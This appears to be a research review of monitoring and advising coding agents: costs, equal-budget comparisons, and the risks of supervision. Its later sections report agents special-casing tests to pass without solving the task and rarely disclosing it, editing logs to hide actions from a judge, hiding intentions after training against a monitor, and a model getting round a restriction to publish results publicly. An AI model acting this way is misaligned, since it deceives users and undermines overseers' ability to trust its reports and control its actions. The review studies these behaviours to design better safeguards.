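If the worker has to wait during each inspection, the monitor's response time adds to the length of the job. If a worker takes ten seconds per step, 400 steps take about 67 minutes. Eighty inspections of ten seconds each would add more than 13 minutes, or 20%. A developer waiting for an answer would notice the delay, but it would matter little in a job that runs overnight.

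SupervisorAgent increased the average time per question from 234 to 321 seconds, or 37%. Nearly all of the delay came from rewriting long tool results. Without the rewriting, the average was 236 seconds, so inspecting errors and loops added little time. This may be partly because corrections saved the agents some steps.

A monitor that runs alongside the worker, as Wink does, avoids that wait, and sessions with Wink were if anything slightly faster. But the worker can continue in the wrong direction until a correction arrives. If a verdict takes 30 seconds and each step takes 10 seconds, the worker takes three more steps before it is corrected. Around step 300 of the 400-step example, it reads about 900,000 tokens in those three steps, mostly from the cache. Someone then has to undo any edits it made during them.

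Which arrangement is faster depends on how often the monitor finds a fault. Let *L* be the time for one verdict, *f* the share of inspections that find a fault and *R* the time needed to undo the extra work. Blocking costs *L* at every inspection. Running alongside costs *L* + *R*, but only when there is a fault. Blocking is therefore faster on average only if

f(L + R) > L

Wink's silent monitor found a fault in 18.6% of its inspections. At that rate, making the worker wait for each verdict saves time only if undoing the extra work takes more than 4.4 times as long as a verdict. A developer may still prefer to make the worker wait, because it can't undo some steps, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and because much of Cadence's gain came from stopping bad steps before they ran. A harness could make the worker wait only before risky steps.

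### When a monitor pays for itself

Let C₀ be the average cost of an unsupervised run and C₁ the worker's average cost under supervision. *M* is the cost of the monitor, including the value of any time lost in waiting. If *V* is the value of a solved task, and supervision raises the success rate from p₀ to p₁, the monitor pays for itself when

V(p₁ − p₀) > C₁ + M − C₀

This threshold can be low. In LivePlan's results with DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Pro, supervision raised the total cost from 5 to 15 cents per task and the resolve rate by 12.3 percentage points, so each additional repair cost about 81 cents. That is very little compared with the cost of a developer's time. The threshold is higher for stronger workers because they gain less from supervision, but the monitor still has to read their work. If a monitor added 10 cents per task but raised the success rate by only one percentage point,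 each additional repair would cost $10.

A monitor that can only stop runs doesn't solve any more tasks, so it has to pay for itself through savings. The amount it saves is roughly the share of spending that goes on failed runs, times the share of that spending in runs the monitor catches, times the part of their cost that is still unspent. With the 32% that Li and colleagues measured, a monitor that caught half of the failures halfway through would save

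0.32 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8%

That 8% saving doesn't account for the monitor's own cost or the value of any good runs it stops. If an average run costs $1, the saving on 100 runs is $8. If a solved task is worth more than about $4, stopping two runs that would have succeeded cancels that saving. This favours messaging the worker before stopping it, as TokenEconomizer's guard does, because a worker that was making progress can still finish the task.

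## Does a supervised worker beat one model given the same budget?

A monitor that pays for itself can still be a poor use of money, because the same sum might solve more tasks if spent differently. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore argues that a group of agents should have to beat the best single agent that the same total budget can buy. Most experiments on supervision use an easier test, comparing a supervised worker with the same worker on a smaller budget.

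A supervised worker has four rivals for the money:

- the same worker with more steps, or more reasoning at each step
- several independent attempts by the worker, with a selector that chooses between them
- the worker reviewing its own code before it submits
- the monitor's model doing the whole task alone

Giving the worker extra steps or extra attempts tests whether the gain comes simply from more computation. Having the worker review its own work tests whether a second model is needed, and running the monitor's model alone tests whether the worker is needed. The Cadence experiments did not include a run of the monitor's model alone.

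If the models have different prices, the budget has to be measured in money. When every agent runs on the same model, researchers often equalise only the tokens that the agents write. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, did this because their single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. If they had equalised all tokens, most of the group's budget would have gone to rereading the same prompts. But developers pay for that reading, so a group that writes the same number of tokens as a single agent can still cost more.

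A fair comparison must also give both sides the same tasks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which doesn't concern coding, single agents used nearly twice as many tokens on average as groups of agents did, because the single agents had been given the kind of task that uses the most tokens.

### Groups of agents on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent group. Each setup had the same total number of reasoning rounds and about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. For coding, the study tested eight models on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 20 from Terminal-Bench.

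The setup most like a supervised worker has a central coordinator that checks the other agents' results before combining them, though unlike a monitor it also divides up the task. Groups with a coordinator solved 50.6% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 52.2% for one agent, and 27.8% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 34.4%. Agents that worked separately without being checked solved 44.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 35.0% on Terminal-Bench. With only 20 tasks, the result for any one model could be off by about 20 points, but the averages over eight models are steadier.

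Checking by a coordinator seemed to limit errors. By a measure taken from the run records, mistakes multiplied 17-fold among separate agents but only about fourfold under a coordinator. However, this measure did not significantly predict success once the analysis allowed for other features of the groups. The budgets seem to have been equal only in reasoning tokens. Groups with a coordinator did no better at coding than single agents, even though the published successes per 1,000 tokens imply that they used about three times as many tokens.

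Other tasks gave very different results. A coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis, where agents could study news and company filings separately. It lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2% in a planning game where each move depended on the one before.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also found that one agent matched or beat groups given the same budget, on questions that require several linked facts. The paper's theoretical explanation is that an agent's message can't contain more information about the task than the context it came from, so every handover risks losing some. As Yang and Shi point out, this argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. A worker that drifts on a long coding task doesn't, so a supervisor reading the same context could notice something the worker has overlooked.

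Yang and Shi tested groups of agents on customer service in about 7,950 simulated conversations, and published their plan before they began. One agent planned and spoke to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy, all with the same model and a shared limit on written tokens. The group did worse than one agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and task, and tied in the other. Its average loss over the main set of results was 28 points. Without a token limit, the group at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens. However, the planning agent never received the descriptions of the tools, which was a serious handicap. About three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written.

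The best evidence on long coding tasks concerns delegation. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared three coding agents with and without sub-agents under the same time limit. The tests included 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 28 from LoopsBench, where an agent completes a long series of programming jobs that depend on one another.

| Agent and model | SWE-bench Verified: alone | With sub-agents | LoopsBench: alone | With sub-agents |
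|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 71.0% | 71.0% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 83.0% | 59.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 77.0% | 59.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The largest gain on LoopsBench was four tasks. The time budgets were equal, but across all the benchmarks the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens when they could create sub-agents. On LoopsBench, Codex used 4.5 times as many, enough for three more attempts at each task without sub-agents.

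Extra attempts can be valuable even when the average score doesn't change. Codex solved 71 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks with sub-agents and 71 without, but each run solved nine tasks that the other failed. A perfect selector choosing between the two runs would have solved 80. A real selector, such as Scout, would solve fewer because it makes mistakes.

One run also shows that delegated work still needs monitoring. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. It gave the parts to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Kimi Code ran out of time before testing the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests. A monitor that knew the deadline could have told it to combine whatever was ready.

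### When a cheap worker and a strong adviser should win

A stronger model may contribute knowledge the worker lacks, unlike additional copies of the worker. Pairing the two saves money if most of the run is routine, such as opening files and running tests, and the worker needs the more expensive model at only a few points.

The stronger model alone will usually solve more tasks than the pair, so a fair test has to allow for its higher price. A developer could always spend an intermediate sum by giving some tasks to the worker and the rest to the stronger model, chosen at random. Let *S* be the success rate and *C* the cost, with subscripts *w* for the worker alone, *a* for the adviser's model alone and *p* for the pair. The pair beats such a mixture if

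(Sₚ − S_w) / (Sₐ − S_w) > (Cₚ − C_w) / (Cₐ − C_w)

To beat one model given the same budget, the pair has to close a larger share of the success gap between the worker and the stronger model than it incurs of the extra cost. Suppose the stronger model alone costs five times as much as the worker, so the extra cost is four times the worker's cost. If consultations add half of the worker's cost, the pair incurs 0.5/4 of the extra cost, so it has to close more than an eighth of the gap. If frequent consultations add three times the worker's cost, it has to close more than three quarters.

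*Ask Your Advisor* applies this test with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the worker and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the adviser. The harness could call the adviser before each new instruction to the worker, when progress stalled, and just before the worker delivered its result. The table compares ways of choosing among these moments on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with results averaged over three runs.

| Arrangement | Resolve rate | Cost |
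|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| Adviser's model alone | 62.0% | $45.90 |
| The cheap model decides when to ask | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Fixed triggers based on Anthropic's guidance | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| Advice at every opportunity, at most 4 times | 34.0% | $21.39 |
| Advice at every opportunity, at most 10 times | 54.7% | $27.81 |
| Learned policy, at most 4 times | 48.0% | $22.09 |

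With $22.09 to spend, a random mixture of the two models would solve about 31.6% of the tasks, so the pair with the learned policy does much better than that. It also beats two independent attempts by the worker, which would cost about $23. Even with a perfect selector, these would solve on average at most

1 − (1 − 0.18)² = 0.328, or 32.8%

The advantage is less certain on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the worker and its supervisor solved 34.7% of tasks for $24.93. Running the worker alone twice would have cost $19.52 and could have solved up to 38.1% of tasks if a perfect selector had picked the better attempt at each one.

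This is the clearest independent evidence in favour of a coding pair, but it lacks an important comparison with the worker alone at higher reasoning effort. The worker ran at low effort and the adviser at high effort, so letting the worker reason for longer might have achieved some of the gain more cheaply. The costs in the table also cover only the evaluation and exclude the 50 other tasks whose outcomes the policy learned from.

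The timing of the advice mattered a lot. The learned policy and the random schedule consulted the adviser about equally often, but the learned policy's solve rate was 20 points higher. More than half of its consultations came just before delivery. When the harness consulted the adviser at every opportunity, up to a limit of four calls, it probably used them up too early, which would explain why raising the limit to ten helped so much. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit from a simple rule that reserves one call for the end.

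The cheap model was poor at deciding when it needed help. It made only 0.41 requests per task on average, and 77% of them came in the last third of the run. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduces a tool that could have the same problem, because it leaves this decision to the worker. Claude Sonnet or Haiku does the task and can call Claude Opus, which reads the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The reply is usually only 400 to 700 tokens long.

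Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its adviser scored 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. However, Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, while Sonnet with the adviser had thinking switched off and received a special system prompt. Some of the saving may come from switching off thinking. Anthropic also says that the pair beat Sonnet alone on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at a lower cost, with thinking off in both cases. It gives no score for Opus alone on either benchmark, although it recommends that customers run that comparison on their own tasks.

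Supervision can also make an agent take fewer steps but solve fewer tasks. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), an untrained adviser was told to make a coding agent more efficient. It cut the agent's average run from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the agent's resolve rate fell from 61.2% to 52.6%.

In 58% of the SWE-bench failures that remained when the learned policy timed the advice, the main problem was that the worker had received relevant advice and not acted on it. A better adviser would help little on these tasks.

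### Does a reviewer need to be a different model?

A reviewer that runs on the worker's own model can still be useful if it starts with an empty context. Cognition uses such a reviewer with its coding agent, Devin. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, and that about 58% of them are severe. It works best when the two agents share no context. The reviewer starts with only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs, so the worker's hours of commands and abandoned ideas don't distract it. In the shop example, a fresh reviewer might ask why a rounding error required changes to invoice.py.

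Devin then uses the user's instructions to decide which reported bugs to fix. This step prevents endless rounds of review and unrequested changes. Yan doesn't report a false-alarm rate or compare this setup with Devin reviewing its own work in its original context. Rajasekaran also favoured a separate evaluator, but he didn't measure the difference either.

In one arrangement in *Ask Your Advisor*, the cheap model judged its own finished attempt and passed the task to the stronger model if the attempt seemed wrong. This solved 52.0% of the SWE-bench tasks for $59.68, which was worse than the stronger model alone and cost more. Yang and Shi also cite earlier work in which repeated attempts with a majority vote often beat self-reflection and debate at the same token budget. Majority voting suits questions with short answers, but two correct bug fixes can look quite different, so coding agents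 need tests or a trained selector to choose among attempts.

### Cognition and Anthropic

Cognition was an early critic of groups of agents. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, June 2025) presents the company's argument that every edit involves unstated choices about style, structure and unusual inputs, and that agents working in parallel make conflicting choices. Handing a task to another agent also loses information, which *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) compares to a game of telephone.

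The next day, Anthropic published an account of its multi-agent research system, in which a lead agent gives parts of a question to sub-agents that search in parallel. Anthropic argued that such groups excel when a task splits into many parallel parts or involves more information than one context can hold. It also reported that a group used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Some of the group's advantage over a single agent may therefore have come from using nearly four times as many tokens.

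The two companies disagreed less than their articles' titles suggest. Sub-agents that only search and report can't make conflicting edits, and Yan later wrote that both articles had reached similar conclusions about where such agents were first useful. The objection to parallel editing applies to Cursor's browser and Carlini's compiler, but not to a monitor that only advises. Cognition has long monitored its own agent, and it says in an interview published by Anthropic that much of its engineering work goes into detecting when an agent is going off track and steering it back.

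By April 2026, Yan had accepted a narrower class of designs, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes the code. He still regards large, unstructured groups as mostly a distraction. In his view, the browser and the compiler had a simple test of success that most real software lacks. Cognition now also lets one Devin divide a large job among several others, though the managing agent tends to give overly detailed instructions for code it doesn't know well.

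Cognition's adviser worked less well than the one in *Ask Your Advisor*. The company let its small, fast model SWE-1.5 consult Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the small model failed to ask at the right times or about the right things. The pattern worked well only when both models were strong, as with Claude and GPT together. Cadence, however, helped its weakest worker most, probably because its harness decides when the stronger model checks the work, so a weak worker doesn't have to detect its own problems. Yan's similar but partial remedy is to have the worker always consult the stronger model at least once.

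He also recommends giving the adviser the worker's full context and asking it a broad question, such as what to do next. If the worker has not opened an important file, the adviser should tell it to read the file and ask again. Otherwise, the adviser tends to guess what the file contains.

### Do the gains shrink as workers improve?

Kim and colleagues propose a rule that adding agents helps if one agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks and hurts if it solves more. The threshold comes from a statistical model of all 260 configurations. In that model, adding agents has a small positive effect of 0.040, which changes by −0.236 for each standard deviation by which the single agent's score exceeds the average. The two cancel at

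0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations above the average

which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four groups would beat one agent in 15 of 16 coding comparisons. But the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the true threshold could be far from 45%. A central coordinator also did worse than one agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agents averaged only 34.4%.

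Yang and Shi found no support for the rule in customer service. In the two cases where it predicted a benefit, the group scored 13 and 22 points below the single agent. They could not tell from their data whether the gain declines as models improve. They also point out that small tests can make the gain seem to decline when it does not. The gain is the group's score minus the single agent's, so it looks too large when the single agent happens to do badly.

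This trap probably can't explain Cadence's results, which come from 300 tasks per worker. Its monitor rescued a net 30% of the tasks the weakest worker had failed alone, but only 9% of those the strongest had failed.

Harder tasks may restore some of the benefit. Li and colleagues tested sub-agents on four long benchmarks. Sub-agents lowered the average share of passing tests by 8.3 points on the benchmark with the smallest programs and raised it by 4.3 points on LoopsBench, which had the largest. These results concern delegation rather than supervision, but Rajasekaran came to a similar view of his evaluator. A better worker could therefore make supervision unnecessary on today's bug reports but still need it on the longer projects developers would then assign.

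No published experiment appears to have compared a supervised worker with all four alternatives, at the same price, on coding tasks that last for hours. The comparison that matters most for 2026 models is also missing. It would test a leading model with an equally strong monitor against the same model alone, with the monitor's share of the budget spent on more reasoning or another attempt. Yan reports real gains from pairing Claude and GPT on Cognition's hardest problems, but gives no figures.

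## What new risks does the monitor bring?

A supervised worker could score higher in a comparison at equal cost and still be riskier to use, because a monitor can do harm that barely shows up in the resolve rate. The most direct harm is interrupting a run that was going well. Monitors often misdiagnose problems and flag successful runs, and the damage depends partly on what they then tell the worker.

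In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured the effect of false alarms. They gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the code left by the earlier ones. Working alone, the models completed 51% of the chains on average. This rose to 59% when they got a message after each faulty submission that verification had failed, and one chance to repair the code. For two of the models, Cuadron and Gupta also sent this message after randomly chosen correct submissions. In about 98% of these cases, the code still passed after the needless repair. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two percentage points. Rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of supervision, but the results were still no worse than without it.

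These false alarms probably did little damage because they named no fault, so a worker that found nothing wrong could leave the code alone. Advice that names the wrong cause is riskier. In the shop example, "verification failed" would at worst make the worker check a good repair again, while "the fault is in invoice.py" could make it edit a file that was fine. A monitor can reduce this risk by passing on evidence instead of a diagnosis. A single message naming the failing tests helped workers about as much as three rounds of plain rejection. But even justified repairs increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which the worker broke something that had worked.

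### Monitors that share the worker's blind spots

A monitor may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this effect in models that judge other models' answers. The judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own provider. They also underrated stronger models, so a monitor weaker than the worker might reject good work.

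Using a model from another company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

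n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three judges, the result is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The correlation also implies that when one judge is wrong, each of the others has about a 60% chance of being wrong too, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

Small open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones (a correlation of only 0.07). By a rough calculation from the published figures, a small model would disagree with a little over half of a leading model's mistakes, while a second leading model would disagree with about 40%. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so a small model would also dispute about a third of the leading model's correct decisions. A monitor therefore needs to be accurate as well as make different errors from the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge tended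 to be wrong on the same cases. Neither study tested live monitoring of code.

Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models as code reviewers. Each model judged 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong, and on average the verdicts were right only 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and OpenAI's three models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. None of the ten was reliable, so switching to another of them would not have solved the problem.

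A separate concern is that a model may favour its own work. Researchers disagree about how strong this self-preference is:

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the names of the models did not remove the bias, and judges favoured other models from their own family by about as much.
- *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in older Claude models, and the opposite in Llama 3 8B.
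- *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), in which judges decided whether an AI reviewer had found an error in a scientific paper, found no family favouritism large enough to distort the results.

The clearest remedy is to review the work in a fresh context, which largely removes the bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote repairs for SWE-bench tasks and rated them. A randomly chosen correct repair scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 99% of the time when GPT-5 rated them in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it wrote and rated a repair in the same reply. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did more reasoning. The bias came from the work appearing as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation. Any goal mode in which the worker audits itself has this weakness.

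The 99% probably differs from the 53% that Cuadron and Gupta found because the two studies used different kinds of code. GPT-5 wrote its repairs in one pass without running any tests, whereas the wrong code in Cuadron and Gupta's study came from agents that had tested it and considered it finished, so the remaining mistakes were probably harder to find. A developer should therefore test a monitor on the kind of code its worker submits.

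### Passing the check without doing the task

Requiring a worker to pass a check before it can finish can lead it to pass the check without solving the user's problem. In the shop example, it could make the program return the expected total for the one order in the test. The test would pass, but other customers would still pay a cent too much.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this behaviour by changing tests so that they contradicted the written specification. A correct program fails such a test, so any pass counts as cheating. Two studies from autumn 2026 used the method on newer models. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120, every time by writing a special case for the faulty test. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated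 in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. Sonnet's rate differed so much between the two studies that the tasks and instructions must matter a great deal. *CheatBench* (2026), which isn't limited to coding, reports rates ranging from 11.2% for Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

The workers usually noticed the conflict but didn't report it. In Ozer and Nti's main study, the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned their special cases unprompted. But when the harness prompted for a final report, the models disclosed all 55 cheats in the study. Asking for such a report is a simple safeguard, although Ghosh tested it only on Claude models.

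Telling the worker what to do about a conflict also reduced cheating more than telling it that someone was watching. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks with the standard instructions, on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the session, and on 1 when told not to write special cases for tests. Ozer and Nti found no reliable effect from a notice that a human auditor would review every change. But when they added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, none of seven models cheated in 280 further runs.

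On larger projects, agents can fall further short of the task while still passing the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to build, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests used several features together. Nearly all of the agents passed the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. For every tenfold increase in program size, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points in the worst tenth of runs. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The paper treats the whole gap as gaming the tests, but some of it may come from honest failures to make the parts work together. Either way, a monitoring loop that relied on the visible tests would have marked the work as finished.

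Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests without editing them maintained ordinary performance, but did not stop them from writing special cases to pass the tests.

A monitor can catch some of the remaining cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests show whether a repair passes but not whether the worker looked up the published solution. A monitor can check for this by reading the trajectory. Ghosh's model judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules caught 27. On the multi-file tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, however, monitors caught only 42% to 65%. In Ghosh's study, 16 of the 55 workers that cheated wrote the special case before running a single test, so a monitor that waits for repeated failures would look too late in those cases.

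The monitor also needs a record that the worker can't change. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh showed that editing a log stored with the worker could hide actions from a simple stand-in for a judge, while a signed copy outside the worker's reach still showed them. Sonnet never touched its log in 40 trial runs, so a protected record is a precaution. Ghosh also cites earlier research in which a model trained too heavily against a monitor learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Developers who train workers on a monitor's verdicts could therefore make that monitor less useful.

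### Loops that don't let the worker stop

A loop that sends the worker back whenever it tries to stop can correct a false claim of success, but it can also keep the worker busy on a task it can't complete. When Cuadron and Gupta repeatedly told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 that their work had failed, the share of mistakes repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight. No round after the fourth added more than three percentage points.

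More attempts can also make the code worse. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests persisted as agents kept working, and grew in several settings. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents resubmit after feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Cheating can also look efficient, since *SWE-Marathon* reports that attempts to exploit the checks used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, although none of them earned a reward.

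*The Coming Loop*, by the programmer Armin Ronacher, describes a slower kind of damage. He finds that models respond to a local failure by adding a local defence, such as a fallback for bad data, when they should make the bad data impossible. If every pass through a loop adds another defence, the program seems more robust but becomes harder to understand. This is one programmer's experience rather than a measurement. He has had good results with loops for porting code, testing ways to make programs faster and scanning for security faults. In most of these cases, either a program can check the result or nobody needs to maintain the code for long.

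A persistent worker may also continue past a point where it should have asked a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often looked for another way. In one test, it had conflicting instructions about where to post its results and published them on a public site, although it was supposed to use only an internal channel. OpenAI suspended access to the model while it built new safeguards. The persistence came from the model, not from a supervision loop, but a monitor that always rejects "I can't do this" could push a less persistent model to behave similarly.

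As one of its new safeguards, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, because actions that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor looks for signs that the worker is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. A monitor that reads only the latest steps, as Cadence's does, could miss a pattern spread over many steps.

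OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

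The loop also needs to give the agent an honest way to stop when a task can't be done. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. On impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Claude Code's "impossible" verdict similarly allows the loop to end, but the evaluator, rather than the agent, has to recognise that the task can't be done.

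### Restarts that lose work or repeat it

A restart can delete good work if the harness returns the project to its last saved version. For example, if the shop's worker has corrected pricing.py but not yet saved the change in Git, a cold restart would discard the correction. To avoid this, the harness can first save the current files as a separate version, which the new worker may inspect or ignore. The restart that offered the old edits to the new worker protected good runs in a similar way.

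Actions outside the code are harder to undo. If the worker has also refunded the overcharged customers and emailed them, restoring the files doesn't take back the money or the emails, and a new worker that starts from the same bug report may send both again. A note saying that the refunds are done would help, unless the session ended after the payment but before the worker wrote it.

The standard remedy in programming is for the harness to give each outside action a unique identifier and record it before the action starts. If the new worker requests the same refund, the payment service recognises the identifier and doesn't pay twice. Where a service has no such feature, the harness can check whether the action has already happened or ask a person. The restart experiments on coding agents don't show how well this works with a language model, because their tasks involved only repairing code.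 Replaying steps from a checkpoint could also repeat an outside action.

Notes saved from one session can also make an agent more likely to cheat in a later one. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents kept memories of earlier, harmless sessions. With these memories, the share of sessions in which Claude Opus 4.8 cheated by changing the tests rose from 21% to 68%. For Claude Fable 5, it rose only from 11% to 14%. A harness that carries notes into a new session should therefore keep facts about the project separate from permissions that applied only to the earlier task, such as permission to edit a test.

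### What people stop noticing

Park and colleagues observed 19 developers supervising coding agents and found a stage that Sheridan's framework doesn't include. They call it "Wait" because the agent works while the developer does something else. Some developers used the time to supervise other agents. One said, "I do something else—other work, or I just watch YouTube." Others alternated between reading the agent's output and ignoring it.

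The developers made up for this partly by reviewing the finished work. In a sample of 30 online discussions, Park and colleagues marked 366 passages about reviewing and only 73 about monitoring. These counts reflect what developers wrote about, which may differ from how they spent their time. Reviewing late has a drawback, because a plan can't include everything a developer wants. One participant explained that the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and that developers see the guesses only during the review.

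If another model does the review as well, the developer may never see those guesses. Ronacher worries that "done" then becomes a message from one machine to another, and that people merge code they can't explain. A team could end up unable to maintain its own program if the models became too expensive or unavailable. Some developers in Park and colleagues' study read the code while the agent worked, or wrote the difficult parts themselves, to keep understanding the system. Neither source compares developers with and without a monitor, so it is uncertain how much the monitor itself reduces their attention.

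### Spending caps and points for human review

A spending cap limits the damage from any of these failures, even if nobody notices them. It has to cover the whole task, including the monitor's calls and every new session, because a per-session cap would reset at each restart. A limit on the number of restarts also has to apply to the whole task. Most experiments on supervision fix such limits in advance and don't test them. Cuadron and Gupta's measurements of repair rounds offer some guidance, as stopping after four rounds instead of eight would have lowered the share of mistakes repaired by at most 12 percentage points.

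Their results also suggest that a person should check a piece of work before the next one builds on it, for example by trying the feature as a customer would. GPT-6 Astra completed 93.9% of requests when no earlier request in the chain was still failing, 78.3% when two were, and 69.1% when three or more were. Harder requests tend to follow a failure, which explains part of the decline. But once a worker had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than one on code that had been right all along.

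In that experiment, hidden tests checked the work and caught every fault they covered. A tired developer would catch fewer mistakes, so a few fixed review points may work better than asking them to watch everything. Actions such as the shop's refunds need their own review point before the worker carries them out.
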